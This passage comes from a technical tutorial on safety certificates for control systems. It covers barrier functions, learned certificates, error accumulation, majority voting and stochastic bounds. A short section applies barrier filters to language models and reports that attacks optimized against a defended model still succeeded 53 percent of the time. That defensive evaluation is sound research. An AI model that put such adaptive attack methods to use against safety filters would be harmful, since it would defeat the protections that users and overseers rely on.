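where γ is a strictly increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Suppose that V stayed above some positive number ε forever. Then every step would lower V by at least γ(ε), and after more than V(x₀)/γ(ε) steps from the start x₀, V would be negative, which is impossible. So V eventually falls below every positive ε. The sequence 1 + 2^(−t) violates the condition because V stays above 1 while the falls shrink towards 0, whereas the condition requires each fall to be at least γ(1). In continuous time, the corresponding condition is dV/dt ≤ −γ(V).

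Strict decrease is enough to guarantee this margin if V and the rule of motion are both continuous and the states with V no higher than its starting value form a closed and bounded set. Under these conditions, the decrease in V at each step has a positive minimum away from the target. This argument does not apply to the halving example, because its rule is discontinuous at x = 1.

Without the disturbance, the room's temperature error follows x′ = 0.5x. V = |x| then halves at each step, so an error of 8 degrees falls below 0.1 after seven steps but never becomes exactly 0. To prove that a system reaches its target exactly, we would need each step until then to lower V by at least some fixed amount.

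With disturbances of up to 1, the error's distance to the interval |x| ≤ 2 at least halves at every step, so the error converges to that interval, though not necessarily to 0. For example, a room that is 10 degrees too warm is at most 3 degrees too warm after three steps.

### Choosing actions that keep the system safe

Instead of proving that a finished controller is safe, engineers can enforce the step condition while the system runs. Ames and colleagues write the safe set as the states where h(x) ≥ 0, so h plays the role of −B. Such a function is a control barrier function if in every state some allowed action achieves

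dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as 0.5h. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. The limit tightens as h gets smaller, and on the boundary h may not fall at all. Outside the safe set h must rise, so the controller also brings the system back if noise or an error in the model has pushed it out.

An ordinary controller proposes an action without regard to this condition, and a filter then replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the condition. For a large class of systems, the condition is a linear inequality in the action, so finding the closest action is a quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers can solve fast enough while the system is running.

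Ames and colleagues apply the method to a car that must keep a minimum time gap to the car ahead. Suppose that the gap has to be two seconds, so h = D − 2v, where D is the distance in meters and v is the speed in meters per second. The car ahead drives at a steady 20, our car drives at 25, and α(h) is 0.5h. If a is our acceleration, then dh/dt = 20 − v − 2a, and the condition becomes

a ≤ (20 − v + 0.5h)/2.

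At a distance of 80 meters, h is 30 and the car may accelerate at up to 5 meters per second squared. At 60 meters, h is 10 and the car may no longer accelerate. At 50 meters, h is 0 and the car must brake at 2.5 meters per second squared or more. If the driver requests an acceleration of 1 meter per second squared throughout, the filter leaves the request unchanged at 80 meters, reduces it to zero at 60 and brakes at 50.

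A requirement that applies only at the end of a movement must first be converted into conditions that can be checked throughout the movement. For example, a robot walking on stepping stones must land its foot within a narrow range. Ames and colleagues required the foot to stay inside one circle and outside another at every moment of the step. They placed the circles so that the only ground the foot can reach between them is the next stone. In simulation, the robot walked across stones at varying distances. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

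The safety theorem for these functions again requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. Ames and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper with the main theorem did not state this condition, although the theorem's proof depends on it.

The theorem also assumes that the action changes continuously with the state, but a digital controller holds each action until its next calculation. Suppose that dx/dt equals the action, h = x and α(h) = 5h. The filter then lets x fall at a rate of up to 5x per second. If the controller chooses the fastest allowed rate and holds it for 0.1 seconds, x falls to half its starting value. If it holds that rate for 0.3 seconds, x falls to −0.5 times its starting value, which is outside the safe set.

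### When no allowed action is enough

Suppose the road is slippery and the car can brake at no more than 2 meters per second squared. At a distance of 50 meters it needs to brake at 2.5, so no allowed action satisfies the condition and the filter's optimization problem has no solution. Whatever the car does, h becomes negative. The car won't necessarily crash, but it can no longer keep the two-second gap.

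Engineers can let the software violate the safety condition by as little as possible so that it always returns an action, but then the proof of safety no longer applies. Ames and colleagues allow this slack only in the condition that moves the system towards its target, so the controller gives up progress when it conflicts with safety. This does not help if the limits on the actions alone make safety impossible.

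Whether the problem occurs inside or outside the safe set also matters. Konda and colleagues describe a system with dx/dt = u, where the action u must be between −1 and 1, the safe states are x ≥ 0 and the condition is u ≥ −x. Inside the safe set, u = 0 always satisfies the condition. At x = −2, the condition requires u ≥ 2, which is not allowed. The system can still return to the safe set with u = 1, but not as fast as the condition requires.

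If the problem occurs inside the safe set, the set is too large, and the usual solution is to find a smaller one before operation begins. For example, suppose a car drives towards a wall at speed v and can brake at a rate of at most b. Every state with a positive distance d to the wall is acceptable in itself, but from some of these states a crash is unavoidable. Those states must be excluded, just as 5 had to count as bad for the counter that must never show 7, because 5 leads to 7.

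Ames and colleagues construct the smaller set from an evasive maneuver, such as swerving or braking hard. They define h(x) as the smallest safety margin the system would have if it began the maneuver at x and never stopped it. If h(x) is at least 0, the maneuver is an allowed action that keeps h at least 0, because the minimum already included every later margin. For the car, full braking takes a distance of v²/(2b), so h = d − v²/(2b). *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) instead shrinks the set by intersecting it with further sets until the controller can keep the system inside the intersection.

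The smaller set is only as reliable as the limits used to calculate it. If the car is moving at 20 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared, it needs 40 meters to stop, so a distance of 50 meters is safe. If rain halves the braking rate, the car needs 80 meters, and if the filter has let it come within 50 meters of the wall, it can no longer stop in time.

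## Learned certificates and the checks that make them sound

The sum-of-squares method finds only polynomial barriers, and only for systems with polynomial dynamics. Neural networks are more flexible, because a large enough one can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

To train a network as a barrier, researchers sample states and compute a loss, a number that measures how badly the current B violates the barrier conditions at those states. For example, if B is 0.3 at a sampled starting state, that adds 0.3 to the loss. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, and a loss of zero means that B satisfies the conditions at every sampled state.

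A system can still be unsafe when the loss is zero. Suppose x starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 at each step, and every x of 1 or more is unsafe. The run becomes unsafe after ten steps. Suppose also that the sampled states are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and let B be −1 up to 0.86 and 1 from 0.89 on, with a steep rise in between. B is negative at the start, positive at the unsafe sample, and doesn't rise on the step from any sampled state, so the loss is zero. But B does rise on the step from 0.8 to 0.9, which the loss misses because 0.8 wasn't sampled. More samples would expose this B, but any finite sample leaves gaps.

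### Training against counterexamples

The usual remedy is a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS:

1. Train a candidate B on the sampled states.
2. Have a solver search the whole region for a state that violates one of the conditions.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the samples and train again.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, B is a barrier certificate.

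Nobody has to trust the network, because the proof depends only on the solver and the model of the system. The same was true of the language model that proposed invariants for processor designs. But the loop may never end. It can't end in the example above, because the system is unsafe and no valid B exists for an unsafe system.

When the equations of motion are polynomial, some solvers can determine whether any state violates the conditions. For equations with sines or exponentials, researchers often use dReal, which tolerates numerical errors up to a chosen size δ. If dReal returns "unsat", no state violates the conditions. If it returns "δ-sat", it may have found a real violation or only a near miss, so the candidate remains unproved.

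In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) sped up this check for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into regions and is linear in each, so its gradient is constant within a region but can jump between regions. An earlier exact method had to examine every combination of regions that meet on the boundary B = 0, up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations for n regions. Ren and colleagues proved that checking the regions one at a time is enough.

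| System | Dimensions | Time per network | Networks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 4 seconds to 13 minutes | 2 of 7 |
| Complex | 3 | 5 seconds to 5.5 hours | 1 of 6 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 8 seconds to 6.3 hours | 2 of 7 |
| Decay | 6 | 6 minutes to 8.6 hours | 2 of 4 |

The method settled all 24 cases, showing that seven of the networks were not barrier certificates. The earlier method verified five of the two-dimensional networks, and on the rest it either reached no conclusion or ran out of memory. Network size matters as much as dimension. For Decay, going from two layers of 8 units to two layers of 12 raised the time from 6 minutes to 8.6 hours.

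### Letting the barrier rise temporarily

Another approach makes the conditions easier to meet. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, adapted k-induction, which for programs assumes several good states in a row. They choose a number of steps k and a small allowance ε, and require:

- Start: B ≤ 0 at every allowed starting state.
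- Exclusion: B > (k − 1)ε at every unsafe state.
- One step: from any state with B ≤ (k − 1)ε, one step raises B by at most ε.
- k steps: from any state with B ≤ 0, B is no higher after k steps than it was before them.

A run starts with B at most 0. During the next k − 1 steps, B can rise to at most (k − 1)ε, which is lower than its value in any unsafe state. After k steps, B is no higher than it was at the start, so the argument repeats. When k = 1, the conditions are the ordinary barrier conditions.

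Wooding and colleagues tested a system with two coordinates, using k = 2 and ε = 0.1. They trained a network with four hidden units on 1,000 sampled states, and dReal found a violation. They added 20 points near it and retrained, and the second candidate passed. This second candidate is not an ordinary barrier, because it rises in a single step from a state that dReal found near (0.639, −2).

The solver used a model of the system instead of its true equations. The researchers had reconstructed this model from one short run and a list of six terms that might appear in the equations. This works if the data contain no noise and the list is complete, but if a term is missing, the solver proves something about a different system.

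The certificate's guarantee also depends on the region that the solver searched. Here that was the square where both coordinates are between −2 and 2, and the theorem assumes that the system never leaves it. But under the published equations, the run that starts at (1, −1) leaves the square on its 18th step, so the certificate covers it only until then. The run stays safe after that because both coordinates keep growing, which takes it away from the unsafe region, but the certificate doesn't prove this.

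### Bounds that cover whole regions

A computer can also check infinitely many states at once by calculating bounds. If x is between 0 and 1, then x² is too, so x² − x is between −1 and 1. The true range is only −0.25 to 0. The calculated range always contains the true one, so this method never accepts an invalid barrier, but it may reject a valid one because the calculated range is too wide. Splitting the region into smaller pieces tightens the bounds.

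*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* describes how to build such bounds into the training loss. In each round, the program encloses the boundary B = 0 in a collection of small sets, bounds the rate of change of B on each, and penalizes the worst value the bounds allow. It treats the starting and unsafe states similarly. A loss of zero is then a proof of safety, so the method needs no separate solver.

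The researchers tested the new method on 13 systems with two to nine dimensions, using ten random starting networks for each. Every run succeeded, and the average time for each system ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the CEGIS loop, succeeded in 70 percent of runs on a six-dimensional system and 80 percent on an eight-dimensional one. On the eight-dimensional system, FOSSIL took 48 seconds and the new method took 1 second. On another system, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19. The new method's perfect success rate depended on choosing suitable settings for each system. On the system where it took 19 seconds, one network design failed in every run, and another succeeded in 0 to 90 percent of runs, depending on how finely the program divided the boundary.

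### The cost of a grid

We can prove that a condition holds at every state by testing it on a finite grid, if we know how fast it can change between neighboring states. We write the condition as g(x) ≤ 0, where g(x) could be B(x′) − B(x), the rise in B over one step. Suppose g changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state is within distance r of a tested point. If every tested point passes with a margin of L·r, so that g is at most −L·r there, then g is at most −L·r + L·r = 0 at every other state, and the condition holds everywhere.

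The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per axis, two dimensions need 10⁴ tests and six need 10¹². At a million tests per second, six dimensions would take about twelve days and ten would take about three million years.

The required margin may still be large. If each axis has length 1 and the tested points are at the centers of the grid cells, a state in six dimensions can be up to 0.005 × √6, or about 0.012, from the nearest tested point. With L = 10, the margin is 0.12. Halving the margin takes 64 times as many tests. L must also be a true upper limit, because an estimate from samples would have the same gaps as the original training.

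Some valid barriers can't pass the check with any margin. If the system has a state where it stays at rest, B doesn't change there, so g is exactly 0. Requiring B(x′) ≤ 0.9·B(x) instead can create a margin, and it still keeps B from becoming positive. If B is −1 at the resting state, the left side is −1 and the right side is −0.9, which leaves a margin of 0.1.

### Checking only the corners

For some systems, a few well-chosen tests can replace the grid. A system is monotone if raising any part of its state or input never lowers any part of its next state. Road traffic can behave like this, since more cars on one stretch now do not mean fewer cars on another later. The room from the previous section is also monotone. Its temperature error follows x′ = 0.5x + w, with w between −1 and 1. Suppose only errors above 3 are unsafe. From x = 2.5 with w = 1, the next error is 2.25. Any lower x or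 w gives a lower result, so this single test proves that an error that starts at or below 2.5 stays in that range and never becomes unsafe.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, extended this to many dimensions. They assume that raising any part of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe, and prove that if such a system is safe, it has a barrier that is itself monotone. They divide the states into boxes and train a network that can represent only monotone functions as the barrier B. In the simplest version, they look for a limit δ such that B is at most δ at every starting state and above δ at every unsafe state. For each box where B is at most δ at the lowest corner, they check that B is still at most δ one step after the highest corner. This covers every state in the box, because B is lowest at the lowest corner, and B one step later is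 highest when starting from the highest corner.

They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 dimensions in 787 seconds, training a controller along with the barrier. On a population model with three or more dimensions, FOSSIL found no certificate within 12 hours, and a method that relied on limits like L ran out of memory at 50 dimensions. Neither FOSSIL nor that method uses monotonicity.

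For a traffic network with 1,000 dimensions, Alavi and colleagues needed few tests, but each was a very long simulation because they used a version of k-induction with k = 50,000. With k = 1, which keeps each check short, a traffic model with just two dimensions needed 103,000 boxes. Many systems are also not monotone. For example, more predators now can mean fewer prey later. One can embed such a system in a larger monotone one, but Alavi and colleagues did not test this in their experiments.

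### Repairing a certificate after a change

A certificate can stop being valid when the system or its surroundings change. With the original heating, the room never gets more than 2 degrees too warm or too cold. If the heating weakens and x′ becomes 0.6x + w, an error of 2 can grow to 2.2, so the step condition fails. A new certificate with a limit of 2.5 works, because 0.6 × 2.5 + 1 = 2.5. If x′ instead becomes 0.8x + w, the smallest limit that works is 5, but errors above 3 are unsafe. No certificate can prove this system safe, so the engineers must change the controller.

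*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different change, in which a new obstacle appears but the laws of motion stay the same. The old step condition still holds, but B may be 0 or less at the obstacle, in which case B no longer excludes every unsafe state. If the controller must also change to avoid the obstacle, the repair must re-establish the step condition for the new controller.

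Lv and colleagues limit the repair to a box around the obstacle. They first keep the controller fixed and change only the last layer of an earlier barrier network. The conditions are then linear in that layer's weights, so they can use a standard optimization program to search for weights that pass a grid check with margins. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well, and if necessary they retrain both inside the box.

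Combining two valid barriers does not always give a valid proof, because a run could enter the box at a state where the old barrier is negative and the new one is positive. The method therefore also checks every possible crossing into or out of the box, comparing the old barrier on one side with the new one on the other.

In tests on four control problems with five new obstacles each, the repair always succeeded. The first obstacle took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, and most later ones took 11 to 85 seconds. Retraining everything worked only for the first obstacle on three of the four problems, and every other attempt exceeded a two-hour limit. With the box at 60 percent of its default size, the repair failed on both problems for which the main results report this test. While a repair is running, the system has no valid certificate for the new obstacle, so it needs another way to stay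 safe, such as stopping.

### A barrier for language-model text

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier to an idealized transformer, the type of network behind language models. A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. The state is every token's list at a given depth, and depth plays the role of time. A state is unsafe if a classifier gives the last token a toxicity score above a chosen threshold. A filter adjusts the first token's numbers to keep the score below the threshold by a fixed margin.

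The guarantee holds only if the prompt starts outside the margin and the score is not rising too fast. If the prompt starts close to the margin, the score must already be falling. The state must also stay in a region where changing the first token affects the score. The theorem further assumes that the filter acts continuously and with unlimited strength, and the model leaves out the random choice of each next token. In 150 simulated runs with two tokens, no score crossed the threshold, but 1.3 percent of the runs entered the margin. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the simulated filter acted only at intervals.

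*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes an earlier result that a toxicity classifier defines a control barrier function for "almost every choice of weights" of a language model. Singh and colleagues point out that the underlying mathematical result applies to one state at a time, so it doesn't show that the filter works at every state for nearly every model. Suppose a model has a single weight w between 0 and 1, its state x is also between 0 and 1, and the filter fails exactly when x = w. At any given state, almost every weight works, but every such model has a state where the filter fails. A specific model therefore needs its own check over all the states it might visit.

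Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied barriers to real language models in *BarrierSteer*. They define the state as the model's internal activity at one layer after each token, and they train a network on labeled responses to recognize unsafe states. They note that the method gives no strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 19.5 percent to zero, but attacks optimized against the defended model still succeeded 53 percent of the time.

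## How small errors at each step add up

When checks are occasionally wrong or steps preserve a property only approximately, the safety of a run depends on its length. Some failures, such as a car hitting a wall, end the run, and for these we want the probability that one happens. Other errors, such as a robot's distance from its planned path, have a size that later steps can shrink or enlarge.

### Failures that end the run

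Suppose each step fails with probability ε. If the steps are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The union bound gives a simpler upper limit of nε, the sum of the chances of failure at each step. For ε = 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000 steps, while the union bound gives 10% and 100%.

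| Steps | Union bound | Independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 5,000 | no information | 99.3% |

The union bound, nε, and the exact formula for independent steps nearly agree when nε is small. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps at 1 percent, the union bound requires a per-step error of 0.00001, and the exact formula allows only half a percent more than that. Establishing such a low rate takes a lot of testing. If the true rate were 0.00001, 300,000 independent trials would still produce no failures about 5 percent of the time.

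The union bound follows from counting failures over a very large number of runs. At most a share ε of the runs fail at step 1, at most a share ε fail at step 2, and so on through step n. These shares add up to at most nε, and the sum counts every failed run at least once, so the share of runs that fail is also at most nε. The bound holds whether or not the steps are independent.

This bound assumes that ε is each step's failure rate in the run itself, and a rate measured on easier test cases may be too low. One way to guarantee that the assumption holds is to show that each step fails with probability at most ε, whatever happened before it. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), von Neumann considered a similar condition for machine parts. Their failures may depend on one another, as long as each part fails with probability at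 most ε in every state of the machine. He called this a good deal more realistic than assuming independence.

This condition also gives a better bound than nε. If all earlier steps succeed, the next one succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the whole run succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the 63 percent in the table is an upper limit on the chance of failure even when the steps are dependent.

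The better bound can fail if ε is only each step's overall failure rate. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 steps fails in every run, and that each step is equally likely to be the one. Each step then has a failure rate of 0.1 percent, yet every run fails. The condition on past events does not hold, because after 999 successes the last step is certain to fail.

If the true failure rate at each step is a constant ε, a long enough run will almost certainly fail, however small ε is. The total risk can stay limited forever only if the risk per step shrinks fast enough. For example, risks of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 percent and so on add up to 1 percent. Some tests for self-modifying systems use shrinking error budgets of this kind.

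### When failures share a cause

Shared causes can also make a run much safer than the union bound suggests. Suppose a misread instruction ruins all 1,000 steps in 0.1 percent of runs and nothing else goes wrong. Each step again fails 0.1 percent of the time, and the whole run fails at the same rate. With this failure rate per step, the total risk can therefore be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 percent.

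Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, studied parts that tend to work or fail together. They call parts associated if any two measures of performance that never get worse when a failed part starts working have a covariance of at least 0. They proved that associated parts are at least as likely to all work, and at least as likely to all fail, as independent parts with the same individual failure rates.

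Huseby and Dahl point out in *STK3405*, a course at the University of Oslo, that someone who wrongly assumes independence will underestimate the reliability of a chain of steps that must all succeed. They prove the opposite for backups, where one working part is enough, so the same assumption can make a system with backups look safer than it is.

Backup reviewers add much less protection when they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 1 percent of dangerous flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same flaw one time in a million. If they have the same training and miss exactly the same flaws, all three miss one flaw in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as many. Partial overlap also matters. If none of them can detect one particular flaw in every 1,000, and their other misses are independent, each can still miss only 1 percent, but all three together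 miss about one flaw in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the independent rate.

### Errors that shrink, persist or grow

Now let e(t) be the size of the error after t steps. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by at most ρ, the error factor, and adds at most ε:

e(t + 1) ≤ ρe(t) + ε

If the run starts without error, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + ρε after two and ε + ρε + ρ²ε after three. In general,

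e(t) ≤ ε(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵗ⁻¹).

For ρ = 1 the sum in parentheses is t, and otherwise it is (1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ). Small changes in ρ lead to very different results:

| Error factor ρ | Bound after 100 steps, ε = 0.01 | Steps until the bound reaches 1, ε = 0.01 | The same, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | never | never |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | about 1,378 | 26 | 49 |

With ρ = 0.9, old errors fade and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − ρ), which is 0.1. "The error is at most 0.1" is an inductive invariant, because 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1. The heated room from the section on barriers works the same way, with an error factor of 0.5. In reinforcement learning, the discount on future rewards also acts as an error factor below 1.

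With ρ = 1, errors neither fade nor grow, so the bound rises by ε at each step. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all errors point in the same direction. If each error were independently +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, the typical total after 100 steps would be about 0.1 instead of 1.

With ρ = 1.1, errors from the first ten steps contribute 61 percent of the bound after 100 steps, while with ρ = 0.9, errors from the last ten contribute 65 percent. Making each step more accurate also helps much less when errors grow. As the table shows, making ε ten times smaller allows ten times as many steps when ρ = 1, but fewer than twice as many when ρ = 1.1.

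When ρ is close to 1, a small mistake in measuring it can change the conclusion. If ε = 0.01, the error never exceeds 1 when ρ = 0.99, but the bound after 1,000 steps is about 21,000 when ρ = 1.01.

If the factor by which each step multiplies an error varies, errors can shrink even when the average factor is above 1. For example, if the factor alternates between 0.5 and 1.6, its average is 1.05, but every two steps together multiply an error by 0.8.

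The factor must also hold for errors as large as the bound. Suppose we know that ρ = 0.9 only for errors up to 0.05. An error of 0.05 can grow to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.055 in one step. We don't know the factor for an error that large, so we can't conclude that errors stay below 0.1.

### Correcting errors by majority vote

Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine made of unreliable parts could carry out long chains of operations. One of his examples is a memory that stores a single bit and flips it by mistake with probability ε in each cycle. If p is the chance that the bit is right, the chance after the next cycle is

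(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

because the bit is right if it was right and did not flip, or was wrong and did. Each cycle therefore multiplies the difference between p and ½ by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 1 percent, a bit that starts out right is still right after 100 cycles with a probability of only 57 percent. A factor below 1 is harmful here, because what fades is the information.

*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) restates a general limit on how much information a noisy gate can pass on. If a gate, the basic component of a circuit, flips its output with probability ε, it can pass on at most a share (1 − 2ε)² of the information it receives about an earlier bit. At ε = 1 percent, this share is 96 percent. After a single chain of 100 such gates, less than 2 percent of the original information can remain, and no later gate can recover the rest.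 Sun's bound adds up the information that can arrive along different paths, so a deep circuit needs many paths to remain reliable.

Von Neumann's remedy was to keep three copies of each bit and let a gate choose the value that at least two of them have. This majority gate is unreliable too, and outputs the wrong value with probability ε. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two copies are wrong with probability

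Θ = 3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. The output error is therefore

η′ = (1 − ε)Θ + ε(1 − Θ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

In the next layer, another majority gate compares three outputs of this kind, each from its own separate copies, and the calculation repeats.

With a gate error of 1 percent and correct inputs, the output error is 1 percent after the first layer and about 1.03 percent after every later one. If the inputs are wrong 10 percent of the time, the error falls to 3.7 percent, then 1.4, then 1.06, before settling at about 1.03. The error stays low because two copies must be wrong together to make a working gate give the wrong output, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time when each copy has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Almost all of the remaining error comes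 from the last gate, so earlier corrections cannot remove it.

This works only if ε is below 1/6. To see why, write η = ½ − d, where d measures how much better than a coin toss each copy is. After one layer, the recursion gives

d′ = (1 − 2ε)(1.5d − 2d³).

For small d, each layer multiplies d by about 1.5(1 − 2ε). If ε is below 1/6, this factor is above 1, so even a slight tendency to be right grows until the error reaches its stable level. If ε is 1/6 or more, d shrinks at every layer. For example, with ε = 20 percent and correct inputs, the error is 20 percent after one layer, 26 percent after two and 30 percent after three, and it keeps rising towards 50 percent.

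Other arrangements of three-input gates cannot avoid this limit, at least in circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved this in 1991, according to *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003). Evans and Schulman found the exact threshold for every odd number of inputs. For five inputs it is about 23 percent.

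Preserving a bit is easier than computing with it. When a gate combines bits that may properly differ, disagreement between them doesn't indicate an error. For such gates, von Neumann had only the union bound, which allows the error to rise from η to ε + 3η. He alternated them with correcting gates, a construction that required ε to be below 0.73 percent. Each additional layer also roughly tripled the number of gates, so a calculation 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many gates.

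Von Neumann therefore proposed a method that needs less hardware, in which a large bundle of lines carries each bit. The bundle represents 1 if at least 93 percent of its lines are on and 0 if at most 7 percent are. Special stages repeatedly push the bundle back towards all on or all off, whichever is nearer. If individual gates fail 0.5 percent of the time, one operation on bundles of 1,000 lines fails about 3 percent of the time. With 10,000 lines, the rate is about 3 in 10 billion. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors.

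### What independence contributes to the vote

These calculations assume that gates fail independently of one another and of the machine's state, and that errors in the copies are independent. Von Neumann called a constant, independent failure rate unrealistic. He also scrambled the lines between stages, because lines that branch from the same source carry the same error. Votes among AI agents depend on a similar assumption about the agents' mistakes.

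A vote keeps independent errors under control, but it cannot correct an error that all the copies share. Suppose that in each layer, with probability 0.0001, a common cause makes all three copies wrong. Later gates then receive three matching copies and pass on the wrong value. Over 1,000 layers, the chance that this happens at least once is 9.5 percent, the same as for a chain of 1,000 steps without redundancy.

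Errors need not be completely independent. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács, 1986) assumes only that, for any m chosen places and times, the chance of errors at all of them is at most pᵐ. This permits some dependence but rules out a strong common cause, since the chance of errors at any three chosen places and times is at most p³.

Gács also criticizes von Neumann for assuming that the intricate wiring between the gates never fails. He studies a row of simple, identical cells in which errors can also damage the system that corrects them. Under a natural rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbors. This repairs a single wrong cell, but two adjacent wrong cells survive because each gives the other a majority. Gács expected such pairs to destroy the stored information after about 1/p² steps, or 10,000 steps at p = 1 percent. He constructed a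 far more complicated rule that works, in which the cells form a hierarchy that continually repairs itself.

### Barriers for systems with random disturbances

An ordinary barrier certificate requires that B never rise. If the disturbances are random, we can require instead that B not rise on average. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, describe conditions of this kind:

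- B is at least 0 at every state.
- B is at most γ at every allowed starting state.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From every state, the expected value of B after one step is at most its current value.

The chance that a run ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most γ. This follows from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. To derive it, we can freeze B as soon as it reaches 1. Its average over all runs then starts at γ or less and never rises. The frozen value is at least 1 in runs where B has reached 1 and at least 0 in all others, so the share of runs where B has reached 1 is at most γ. This is true after any number of steps, so the bound holds for runs of unlimited length.

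For example, suppose B starts at 0.01, goes up or down by 0.01 with equal probability at each step, and stops when it reaches 0 or 1. It reaches 1 with probability exactly 1 percent, so the bound can't be improved in general.

Without the first condition, B could continue below 0, and the same random walk would eventually reach 1 with probability 1, even though its expected value never rises. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) discusses this restriction and derives other bounds from Freedman's inequality, which uses limits on the size and variability of B's changes.

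The last condition concerns the average of B over the possible next states, which can differ from B at the average next state. Suppose that B = x² and the next x is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The average next x is 0, where B is 0, but the average next B is 0.25. A check that used only the average next state would underestimate the average next B. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this difference in its safety filters.

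For many systems, no useful B satisfies the last condition. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, for instance, they can be arbitrarily large. Cosner and colleagues note that one will eventually push the system out of any bounded safe set, so the chance of failure over unlimited time is 1.

Jagtap and colleagues therefore allow the expected value of B to rise by up to c at each step. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most γ + cT. The proof adds to B an allowance that starts at cT and falls by c at each step. The sum starts at γ + cT or less, never rises on average and stays at least 0 until step T, so Ville's inequality applies to it.

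If B starts at 0.01 and never rises on average, the risk is at most 1 percent, however long the run. If B may rise by an average of 0.001 per step, the bound on the risk is 11 percent after 100 steps. After 990 steps it reaches 100 percent and no longer guarantees anything.

The union bound is a special case. Let B be 0 until the first failure and 1 from then on. If each step fails with probability at most ε whatever happened before, the expected value of B rises by at most ε per step, so the probability of a failure within T steps is at most εT.

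According to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), most work on barriers for random systems relies on conditions of this type. The paper proves such a bound differently, by comparing B with the exact risk, which one can in principle calculate backwards from the last step. For large systems this takes too much computation, but a barrier gives an upper limit on the risk without it.

Cosner and colleagues point out that the bound γ + cT takes no account of steps that shrink B. They study systems in which the expected next value is at most αB + c, where α is below 1. In these terms, if c is at most 1 − α, their theorem limits the chance that B rises above 1 within T steps to

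1 − (1 − γ)(1 − c)ᵀ.

With the same starting value of 0.01 and c = 0.001, this gives 10.4 percent after 100 steps, slightly lower than 11 percent, and 64 percent after 1,000 steps.

Here, unlike with errors of limited size, the shrinking factor does not keep the risk low forever. With α = 0.9, the expected value of B never exceeds 0.01, because 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.01. So at any moment, the chance that B is above 1 is less than 1 percent. But B can cross the limit at any step, so the risk adds up over a run. Suppose a system is unsafe at each step with probability 0.001, independently of the other steps. It is almost certainly safe at any given step, but over 1,000 steps it has a 63 percent chance of being unsafe at least once. If the first unsafe state is a crash, the system's ability to recover from unsafe states does not help.

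## Bellman consistency

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, numbers that score each step. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a value function V predicts how much reward the policy will collect from each state onwards. Testing this prediction directly requires watching the rest of the run. It takes less work to check one step, by testing whether the value of a state agrees with the next reward and the value of the next state.

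Later rewards usually count for less. A discount γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. If the policy collects reward r in state s and moves to state s′, its true values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r + γV(s′)

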